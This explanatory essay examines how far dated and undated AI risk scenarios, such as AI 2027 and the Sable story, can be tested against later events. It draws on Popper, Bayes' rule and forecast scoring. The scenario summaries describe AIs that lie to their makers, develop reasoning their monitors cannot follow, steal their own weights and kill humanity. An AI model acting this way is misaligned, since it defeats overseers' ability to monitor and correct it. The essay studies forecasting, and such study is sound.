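# Dated and undated AI risk scenarios: how far each can be tested against later events

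## What AI risk scenarios claim, and what it means to test one

An AI risk scenario is a connected story of how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Book-length warnings go back at least to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the first on the list in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Warnings have since also appeared in essays, reports and whole websites. Most scenarios concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Many also depend on misalignment, which means that an AI's goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

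Some AI risk scenarios name the month in which each event happens, while others describe an outcome without saying when it will happen. This difference matters to anyone comparing a scenario with events since its publication, and two works from 2025 show it clearly.

### Two accounts from 2025

The first comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It begins in mid-2025, when unreliable AI agents appear that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its own AI to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026, China's leadership commits to the race and begins to pool its companies' research. Early in 2027, AI systems automate coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Each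 new system then speeds up the research that produces the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. Along the way, the systems acquire long-term goals of their own. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has lied to them about research that might expose those goals, and the discovery leaks to the public.

At that point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, according to AI 2027's own summary, OpenBrain presses on and the US government deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots, and once there are enough, it releases a bioweapon that kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design whose reasoning humans can read and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company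 leaders and officials. The committee uses its power largely well. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it accepts a deal.

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the present to mid-2025 and then repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", and neither ending is a recommendation.

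The 2027 in the title was the authors' mode, the single year in which they thought AI at this level was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely to have arrived, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the co-author Scott Alexander, put Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and those of other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than the team's middle expectation but still plausible.

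The other account appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2025. Three chapters tell the story of an AI named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story opens at a company called Galvanic, which runs its new model on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on hard math problems. During the night, Sable develops a way of thinking that Galvanic's monitoring systems cannot follow. It plants thoughts in its own work so that later training will reinforce them, and after its release to corporate customers, its copies start to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and set up an unmonitored copy, which gathers money, followers and access to laboratories.

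Some months later, a virus designed by Sable gives people a mild cold and, about a month after that, an average of twelve kinds of cancer each. Humanity gives every available processor to the smaller version of Sable to search for cures, and robots replace the workers who died. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence. It then wipes out humanity, perhaps deliberately and perhaps as a side effect of industry that boils the oceans by using them as coolant.

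The story gives quite exact intervals between events but ties none of them to a calendar year, so no event in it can be late. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction", because every choice of detail lowers the odds of that particular path, even where each looks plausible alone. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they set it close to the present because a story set further off would need more invented technology and would be harder to write. The same page sketches other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years before a breakthrough. In another, no breakthrough comes, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until one day the machines could win if they tried.

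The authors claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They compare this to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A spectator cannot foresee the program's moves but can foresee who will lose. They call the loser an "easy call" and the moves "hard calls". The date is also a hard call, and in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they decline to predict it.

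### Predictions, illustrations and planning exercises

The two stories read alike but have different purposes. *AI 2027* is a prediction meant to match later events, so a mismatch counts against it. The Sable story is an illustration meant to make an abstract argument vivid. According to the book, its case rests on the arguments in its first part. Showing that no company will ever run a 16-hour test on 200,000 processors would therefore not refute anything the book asserts.

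A story meant as an illustration can still rest on an undefended claim about the world. Sable grows much more capable when it runs on more processors at once, which lets a single AI go from safe to dangerous in one night. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Alexander objected to this device. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, it is their main disagreement with more moderate researchers and they should defend it. If they don't, he could see little reason to include it except to make the story favor their conclusion. The objection has some force. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that other openings lead to the same outcome, but that is also a substantive claim, and one story cannot establish it.

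Scenarios also serve as planning exercises, in which planners write several futures and ask how an organisation would cope with each. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has published a set that can be used this way. Its scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated control over it is. In one of them, "The Plateau", models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, and there is a shift towards smaller, cheaper models in 2027. If events did not match these dates, the set as a whole would not be refuted, because its scenarios exclude one another and at most one could happen. A dated scenario is therefore a prediction only if its author also claims that events will match it.

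A single text can mix these purposes. *AI 2027* has two endings that cannot both happen, so the firm part of its prediction is the events before the story splits. Its step-by-step method first led to the race ending, and the slowdown ending was added to show an alternative.

Several other accounts come up often in the debate. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, tried the method that *AI 2027* later used. He wrote a history of 2022 as realistically as he could, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was close. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is an argument in numbered premises with hardly any story. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected a sudden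 machine coup as the likely form of failure and described two other routes. In one, institutions get better at pursuing what they can measure, and human values slowly lose influence. In the other, influence-seeking AI systems spread until there is a breakdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people gradually losing control of the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that once made people necessary.

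| Account | Does it give dates? | Does it give probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019) | No | No |
| Carlsmith's report (2021) | One deadline, 2070 | Yes, for each premise and for the conclusion |
| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Yes, year by year from 2022 to 2026 | None for the story as a whole |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Yes, for the main milestones up to about 2030 | Mostly in words, such as "strikingly plausible" |
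| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | No | No |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) | Yes, by month or part of a year | For the arrival of key systems, in supplements; none for the story as a whole |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | No | No figure; a flat conditional claim |

The authors may have a view even where the last column has a "no". Alexander found Yudkowsky's institute cagey about its probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and guessed that the figure was around 95 to 99%.

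### Forecasts and the rules that settle them

A scenario can't be graded as a whole, so a reader has to break it into forecasts. A forecast is a claim about what will happen within a set time, usually with a probability. It also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Without them, two honest people can look at the same events and disagree about the result.

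The predictions in *AI 2027* vary widely in how well they can be tested. Its section on mid-2025 describes personal-assistant agents that "struggle to get widespread usage", but "widespread" is not defined, so a defender and a critic could each pick a number of users to suit their case. In a note to the same passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast much more precisely that these agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38% and a typical skilled non-expert human scores about 70%. A reader can look up the score, but some room for argument remains because the note omits two details that a forecasting tournament would specify beforehand: the last day that counts as mid-2025, and whether a company's own test result is good enough.

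The broader property is falsifiability, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The OSWorld forecast is falsifiable because a best score of 50% throughout 2025 would have shown it to be false. "AI will change society in ways we cannot foresee" is not, because almost any future is compatible with it. A claim can also be falsifiable without a date. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares would be false if a company built a superintelligence with today's methods and people were still alive and well a century later. That observation is possible, though hardly anyone could arrange it as an experiment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory behind the claim makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that exist before superintelligence.

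### Testable, tested and true

Whether a claim can be tested depends on what it says and on whether anyone can make the relevant observation in time to use it. Whether it has passed depends on the record so far. Its truth depends only on what the world is like, so a claim can turn out to be true even if nobody was ever able to test it.

Two old cases, both of which Yudkowsky and Soares cite for a different purpose, show that whether a claim can be tested is separate from whether it is correct. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years to develop. This claim was testable, and the Wright brothers refuted it a little over two months later. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped to warn the US government that a nuclear weapon was possible. He could not say when one would be ready, so officials had no timetable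 to check the warning against, but it proved correct when the first bomb exploded six years later.

Success in early tests can also mislead. If every forecast in *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 had come true, that would be good evidence that its authors understood benchmarks, spending and the pace of research. It would be weaker evidence that a superintelligence would deceive and kill its makers, because someone who expected AI to stay under control could have forecast the same benchmark scores. If the early dates slip, which the authors and others have checked for in grading the forecasts, the same sequence of events might still happen later. As of October 2026, the events in the chapters on automated research, the fork and both endings are still in the future, so those chapters are dated but untested. The Sable story has no dates, so it can never be tested this way, and a reader who wants to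 know whether its ending is right has to examine the argument behind it.

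## What a date adds

No one can show that the Sable story is late, and the same is true of any claim that something will happen "one day". Popper explained why in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which he published in German in 1934. He called a claim "strictly existential" if it says that something exists without limiting where or when to look for it. A single find verifies such a claim, but no failed search refutes it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses "unicorns exist" as its example. Popper later made up another, the claim that there is a sequence of Latin couplets that will make the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. Reciting ten thousand couplets without success wouldn't refute this claim, because the right sequence may be one that nobody has tried yet.

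By contrast, one white raven would refute a "strictly universal" claim such as "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens could prove it. Popper called both kinds of claim "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each in only one direction.

"AI will one day take over" is a strictly existential claim with no deadline. A takeover would verify it, but no period without one could refute it, because a takeover could still come later. The denial, "AI will never take over", is strictly universal, so a takeover would refute it but no period without one could prove it. The sceptic's position is therefore falsifiable and the pessimist's is not, but only because of the logical form of the two claims. "Someone will one day cure Alzheimer's disease" has the same form as the takeover claim, and few people would object to it for that reason.

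Adding "by the end of 2030" limits the claim to a finite number of days. On 1 January 2031, people will be able to tell whether it was true, provided its author has said what counts as taking over. A deadline matters even more for a claim about human extinction. Nobody would be around to record that the claim had come true, so living people can only ever find it false, and they can do that only if it has a time limit.

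### "Eventually", "by year Y" and "if X, then Y"

Many warnings about AI are conditional, rather than predictions that something will happen by a deadline or "one day". An example is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Form of claim | What would show it to be true | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will eventually take over" | A takeover at any time | Nothing |
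| "AI will take over by the end of 2030" | A takeover before 2031 | The start of 2031 with no takeover |
| "If anyone builds X, disaster Y will follow within ten years" | Nothing conclusive, though each X followed by Y supports it | One X with no Y ten years later |

The conditional claim covers every X that anyone might build, so a single counterexample would refute it. But it can be tested only once X exists. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim will never be tested. Calm years before one is built count neither for nor against the claim, so a critic can't refute it by pointing out that AI has not killed everyone yet.

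The "within ten years" in the last row is also easy to overlook. Suppose a company builds X and five years later no disaster has happened. If the claim was only that disaster would follow, its defender can answer that it still will. "If X, then eventually Y" is even harder to test than a plain "eventually", because no observation could settle it in either direction. A time limit counted from when X is built solves this problem. It doesn't require a calendar year, so an author who has no idea when superintelligence will arrive can still say how long afterwards the disaster should come.

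### What quiet years are worth

If someone predicts a catastrophe within 20 years and 18 of them pass without one, most observers will have started to doubt the prediction well before the deadline. Popper's logic doesn't capture this gradual doubt, because it treats a prediction as either falsified or not, and this one can't be falsified until the 20 years are up. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much observers should doubt the prediction before then.

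The rule begins with a prior, which is the probability someone gives a view before seeing the evidence, and turns it into a posterior, the probability afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under its rival. A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally probable under both views, so the odds between them stay the same. A ratio of one half cuts the odds in half.

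Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain catastrophe will ever happen, and that if it does, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next 20 years. Ten years then pass without it. That was certain if the catastrophe is never coming, but only 50% likely if it is, because half of the possible dates were in the second decade. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 to 1, so the odds of catastrophe fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. After eighteen years without it, only a tenth of the possible dates remain, so the odds are 1 to 10 and the probability is 9%.

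| Quiet years so far | Chance of this much quiet if the catastrophe is coming | Probability that it is still to come | Probability that it comes in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 43% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 25% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 18 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column may be surprising. As years pass without a catastrophe, it becomes less likely ever to happen but, until the very end, more likely to happen in the next year, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. After fifteen years, two people who started from these same assumptions could differ without either having made a mistake, with one more relaxed about the long run and the other more nervous about the next year.

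How far the probability falls as years pass without the catastrophe depends on how the person spread it over time. Suppose instead that the catastrophe, if it is coming, has the same small chance of striking in every year in which it hasn't yet struck, which gives an exponential distribution of dates. If the median is 200 years, the yearly chance is about 0.35%, and there is a 97% chance that the first ten years pass without the catastrophe even if it is coming. Those ten years therefore lower the person's 50% only to 49%. It would take 200 years without the catastrophe to lower it to 33%, and more than 650 to lower it to 9%.

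A person can state a spread like this without naming any date, because one yearly figure is enough. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring the forecasts of political experts. With his co-authors, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), he gives the formula for adding up a constant risk:

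probability within T years = 1 − (1 − yearly probability)^T

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century if each year is independent. People often mistakenly add the annual chances, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%.

An author who says only "eventually" gives the reader nothing to put in the table's second column. Ten quiet years might have had a 2% chance under the author's view or a 99% chance, so a reader who began 50% confident in that view could end anywhere between almost nothing and almost 50%. The reader can choose how to spread the probability across the years, but then the quiet years test the reader's guess about timing. A deadline alone helps a little, because it fixes the last row of the table, where the chance of continued quiet reaches zero, but it leaves the earlier rows blank. Someone who says "by 2045" may expect nearly all the danger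 in 2044, in which case a peaceful 2040 is almost no evidence against them.

Later events are harder to interpret when the catastrophe would leave no survivors. In *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom considered physical disasters that could destroy a planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum. They noted that our being alive does not seem to rule out even a very high rate of such disasters, say one every 10,000 years in a typical part of the cosmos, because only planets that escaped would have observers. They used the Earth's formation date to correct for this, and arrived at an upper limit of roughly one such disaster per billion years. If the same reasoning applies to AI, years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than the table suggests. The problem does not affect evidence about catastrophes that leave people alive, or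 about the visible earlier steps that dated scenarios place before extinction.

### "Merely off on timing"

When a predicted event fails to arrive, the forecaster can always say that it is late. Tetlock heard this from experts whose political forecasts had failed. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (Tetlock, 2002), he followed experts as events seemed to confirm or contradict their predictions, and examined how far those who were wrong relied on what he called belief-system defences. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) catalogues these defences, which a CXO Advisory summary lists as including "off on timing" and the claim that the event nearly happened. Tetlock used Bayes' rule as the benchmark for whether the experts had changed their minds by as much as their own earlier forecasts required.

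The defence that a prediction is merely late changes "by year Y" to "eventually" after year Y has passed, so later events can no longer prove the claim wrong. The defence is sometimes reasonable, because predicted events do sometimes happen late, but the expert should still become less confident. How much less depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose an expert gave a 50% chance that some country would ever break up, and an 80% chance that a break-up, if it came, would come within five years. If five years pass without one, the expert can still say that the break-up may be late, but should lower the probability that it will ever happen from 50% to about 17% (odds of 1 to 5).

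An open letter from 2010 is an example of a warning without a deadline. The US Federal Reserve, chaired by Ben Bernanke, was planning to buy bonds on a large scale to push interest rates down, a policy called quantitative easing. In *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, which the Manhattan Institute has republished, a group of economists, investors and writers asked him to stop, warning that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". They did not say how much inflation they meant, how likely it was, or by when it would appear.

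The Fed went ahead. By October 2014, inflation was still low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Bloomberg News (2014) interviewed nine of the 23 signatories on its list, and everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to a blog post in which he had written: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". He predicted core inflation above 2% but said he didn't know when. Geoffrey Wood, an emeritus professor of economics, thought everything had turned out as the letter said, but that economists should be more careful about timing, which he called "close to totally unpredictable".

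Others changed what they were measuring. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, told Bloomberg that there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street rather than at the checkout. The editors of e21, the Manhattan Institute site that carried the letter, conceded in *We Were Right* that standard measures did not suggest strong inflation. They expected it to rise once the Fed stopped buying or banks felt confident enough to lend, but again gave no date.

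Ferguson was right that the letter only warned of a risk. He and the fund manager Cliff Asness both made this argument, as the economics blog Uneasy Money reported, and a warning can be sound even if the harm never arrives, just as wearing a seat belt is sensible even if you never crash. But if no outcome could contradict the warning, the signatories would earn no credit if the harm did arrive. *Letters and Numbers* (2014), a post from the same month on the blog The Big Questions, asked whether they should be ashamed or had anything to apologise for, but the wording of the letter gives no way to decide.

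Without a date, the letter left unclear how much a period of low inflation should count against it. Suppose a reader in 2010 gave even odds that the purchases would ever cause serious inflation. If the signatories meant that such inflation, if it came at all, had a 90% chance of appearing within four years, the reader should have lowered that probability to 9% after four years without it. If they meant that it was equally likely to come at any point in the next thirty years, the reader should have lowered it only to 46%. The letter is compatible with both readings. In the year to June 2022, US consumer prices rose by 9.1%. A signatory could call that a vindication after eleven and a half years, but a critic could answer that a pandemic, a war in Europe and a new and larger round of bond purchases had come in between, and the letter gives no basis for deciding who is right.

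### An honest revision and a moved deadline

Forecasters should change their dates as they learn more, so a changed date doesn't prove evasion. An outsider can tell an honest revision from an evasive one if the forecaster published an arrival-time distribution (the probability they give to each possible date) beforehand. The distribution determines in advance how much each year without the predicted event counts against the forecast.

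In the 20-year example, the median date of the catastrophe, if it happens, is year 10. After ten years without a catastrophe the median moves to year 15, and after eighteen it moves to year 19, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Meanwhile, the probability that the catastrophe is coming falls from 50% to 33% and then to 9%. Someone who moves a deadline in the bad sense changes the date but keeps the probability at 50%. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to check the overall probability as well as the new date.

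A forecast can be consistent even if it draws the old complaint that the technology is "always twenty years away." If a breakthrough has the same chance of happening every year, and that chance makes the median wait twenty years, then twenty years is the correct answer every time anyone asks. But a forecaster who started with even odds that the breakthrough was possible at all should put that probability at 33% after twenty years of waiting and at 20% after forty. They can keep giving the same estimate of the wait, but they need other evidence to stay as confident that the breakthrough is possible.

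Forecasters often have reasons to revise a date besides the passing of time. They may learn that chips are improving more slowly than expected, or that a new training method works better, and either could move the date by more than the passing of time would. If they have published a probability distribution over dates, readers can work out how much of a revision comes from the passing of time alone and ask for reasons for the rest. *AI 2027* published distributions for its key systems before revising its dates, so readers can do this calculation for its revisions.

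Popper thought that science needed a rule of method here as well as logic. His highest rule was that no other rule of science should protect a statement from falsification, and allowing the excuse "it is merely late" without limit would break it. In a more practical proposal along the same lines, Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools of thought to negotiate "reputational bets" before the event. Each side would commit to how far it will change its view if the other's prediction comes true, and public scorecards would then be kept so that people honour the bets.

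### Where a date helps less

The deadline adds little to the best-known dated estimate of AI catastrophe, which comes from Carlsmith's 2021 report. He gave each of the report's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would do for those plans | 65% |
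| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

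Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he wanted to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". The claim meets that standard, but it gives almost no feedback for most of the decades before then. If the 5% is spread evenly across the 50 years from 2021 to 2070, five years without a catastrophe reduce it to 4.5%, and 25 such years reduce it to 2.6%. Reaching the end of 2070 without a catastrophe would barely favour a sceptic who considers it impossible, because Carlsmith gave that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic gives it 100%, a likelihood ratio of 0.95. A catastrophe by then would favour Carlsmith's estimate enormously.

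Forecasters can shorten the wait by putting several deadlines on the same question. Tetlock and colleagues used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether various countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The later set also covered changes to borders. The researchers could not finish scoring the 25-year forecasts until 2022, and a few questions about nuclear war run until 2097, but the short-range forecasts provided evidence much earlier. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. Results for near deadlines therefore seem to offer some evidence about far ones, though the researchers warn that their samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry. Carlsmith's premises could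 also provide early evidence, because the first premise and the one about a trillion dollars of damage could come true long before 2070.

A date is no help if the event is vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by the funder Open Philanthropy, looked into the record of old long-range forecasts, and its main finding was that little could be learned from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, and the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Carlsmith cautions that he has put probabilities on imprecise claims. A clairvoyant could probably tell whether AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, but would find it harder to tell whether incentives had been "strong".

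A date can also be arbitrary. Nothing in Carlsmith's argument singles out 2070, and he says that the main arguments don't need the relevant systems to arrive in any particular period. If humanity lost control in 2071, his dated claim would be false, but his reasoning about power-seeking would still look very good. Similarly, if officials in 1939 had pressed Szilard for a year and he had said 1944, his forecast would have failed, but ignoring him for that reason would have been a serious mistake. How much a missed date counts against an argument depends on where the date came from. If an author derived it from a trend in computing power, missing it casts doubt on the trend or on what the author inferred from it, whereas missing a date chosen as a round number is very little evidence against the author's other beliefs.

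Lastly, adding a deadline makes a claim less likely to be true. Any future in which AI takes over by 2030 is also one in which it takes over by 2070, and one in which it takes over eventually. An undated prediction of takeover is therefore at least as probable as any dated version, and usually more probable. An author who cared only about being right would leave the date out. Popper recognized that a claim is less probable the more it rules out, but he still preferred claims that rule out more, because those are the ones people can learn from when they turn out to be wrong.

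Authors can give both dated and undated estimates. Someone can say that they think a takeover 50% likely in the long run, 15% likely by 2035 and 30% likely by 2050. This keeps the weaker, safer claim and adds dated ones that later events can count against. A person who finds the timing very uncertain can spread the probability over a century or two. Unpredictable timing, which Wood cited for inflation and Yudkowsky and Soares cite for superintelligence, is therefore not a good excuse for leaving out dates. In the 200-year example, though, a decade of quiet moved the estimate by only one percentage point. A forecast that wide may be honest, but its readers will learn very little from events in their own lifetimes about whether it was right.

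## What a probability adds

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were weaker, saying that such systems "could" arrive by then or that progress was "pretty well on track".

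If mid-2027 passes without such AI, a forecast worded as "we expect" will have been wrong, but one worded as "could" will not, because many things that could happen never do. If the systems do arrive on time, the person who wrote "could" will look prescient. Readers therefore can't work out from a date alone how much a year without such AI should count against a forecast, because "could happen by 2027" is compatible with a probability of either 1% or 90%.

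### "A serious possibility"

Stronger phrases than "could" have a similar problem. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, US intelligence officials concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the intelligence officials had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the policy planning head, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

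Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant when they agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance. When no attack came, the member who had meant 20% could regard the estimate as a success, while the one who had meant 80% should have regarded it as a failure, although both had approved the same sentence. Like that State Department official, Aschenbrenner's readers have to guess what odds he means by "strikingly plausible".

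Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. They wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to attach an adjective to it. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted. One thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and Kent admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. He also noticed that an analyst who follows the table and calls a 30% chance of something grave "improbable" will probably sound dismissive. This matters for warnings of catastrophe, because a 30% chance of something that grave is highly significant.

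### Scoring a forecast

A number removes the ambiguity and lets anyone grade the forecast afterwards. Two formulas are in wide use. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

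logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect score is again 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers.

Under both formulas, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely but says 100% to sound decisive. They should expect a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect from saying 70%. The formulas differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, but later successes can improve their average. Their logarithmic score is minus infinity, and their average stays there no matter how many later forecasts succeed.

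For example, the Redwood Research post assumes that Anthropic's prediction meant a probability of about 50%, but puts the chance at about 6%. Under the post's proposed rule, the prediction has clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of the following: run AI research almost without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

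| Forecast | Brier score if powerful AI arrives | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it arrives | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, taken as 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Redwood Research, 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 | −2.81 | −0.06 |

If powerful AI does not arrive, Redwood's forecast will score much better than Anthropic's on both measures. But Anthropic's forecast also gave that outcome a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.94 to 0.50, a little under 2. A reader who started undecided between the two forecasts should end up 65% confident in Redwood's. An arrival would be stronger evidence, because the ratio would be more than 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and the same reader should become 89% confident in Anthropic's.

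A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. Checking this takes many forecasts, and ten are too few. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to each of ten independent events that really have a 50% chance. Seven or more will still happen about one time in six, and the forecasts won't look too high. With a hundred such events, the chance that 70 or more happen is about 1 in 25,000.

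Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.09.

Calibration is harder to judge in dated AI scenarios because their forecasts are not independent. *AI 2027* contains many predictions about benchmarks, spending and research speed, and most depend on the same view of how fast AI progresses. Dozens of forecasts may therefore succeed or fail together, depending on whether that view is right. Fifty forecasts of this kind may reveal little more about forecasting skill than five unrelated ones would.

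### The most likely year and the middle year

The authors of *AI 2027* did publish probabilities, but many people still took the year in the title for a deadline. Part of the trouble is that the most likely year for an event can be well before the date by which it is 50% likely. Advanced AI cannot arrive in the past, but all sorts of obstacles could delay it for decades. A forecaster's probabilities therefore tend to rise to a peak within a few years and then trail off slowly. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. Here is an invented example, seen from the end of 2025:

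| When the AI system arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 22% | 82% |
| After 2040, or never | 18% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is late 2029, when the running total reaches 50%. This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also give a 72% chance that the system will not have arrived by the end of that year.

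The year in *AI 2027*'s title was Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the team started the first draft in January 2024, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. The team defines AGI as AI that beats the top human experts at practically every mental task. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of an AI safety podcast, that the team kept 2027 because moving the story to a later year would have taken a lot of work. Astral Codex Ten had given much the same reason at the launch, and added that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031.

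Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead. In the interview, Lifland put his median for an AI that can fully automate coding at about 2032 and his median for AGI at 2035. His median for the time between the two is about 1.25 years, even though the median dates are three years apart. Both the date of the first system and the length of the gap have long tails, and the median of the sum of two such quantities can be later than the sum of their medians.

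### How the press read 2027

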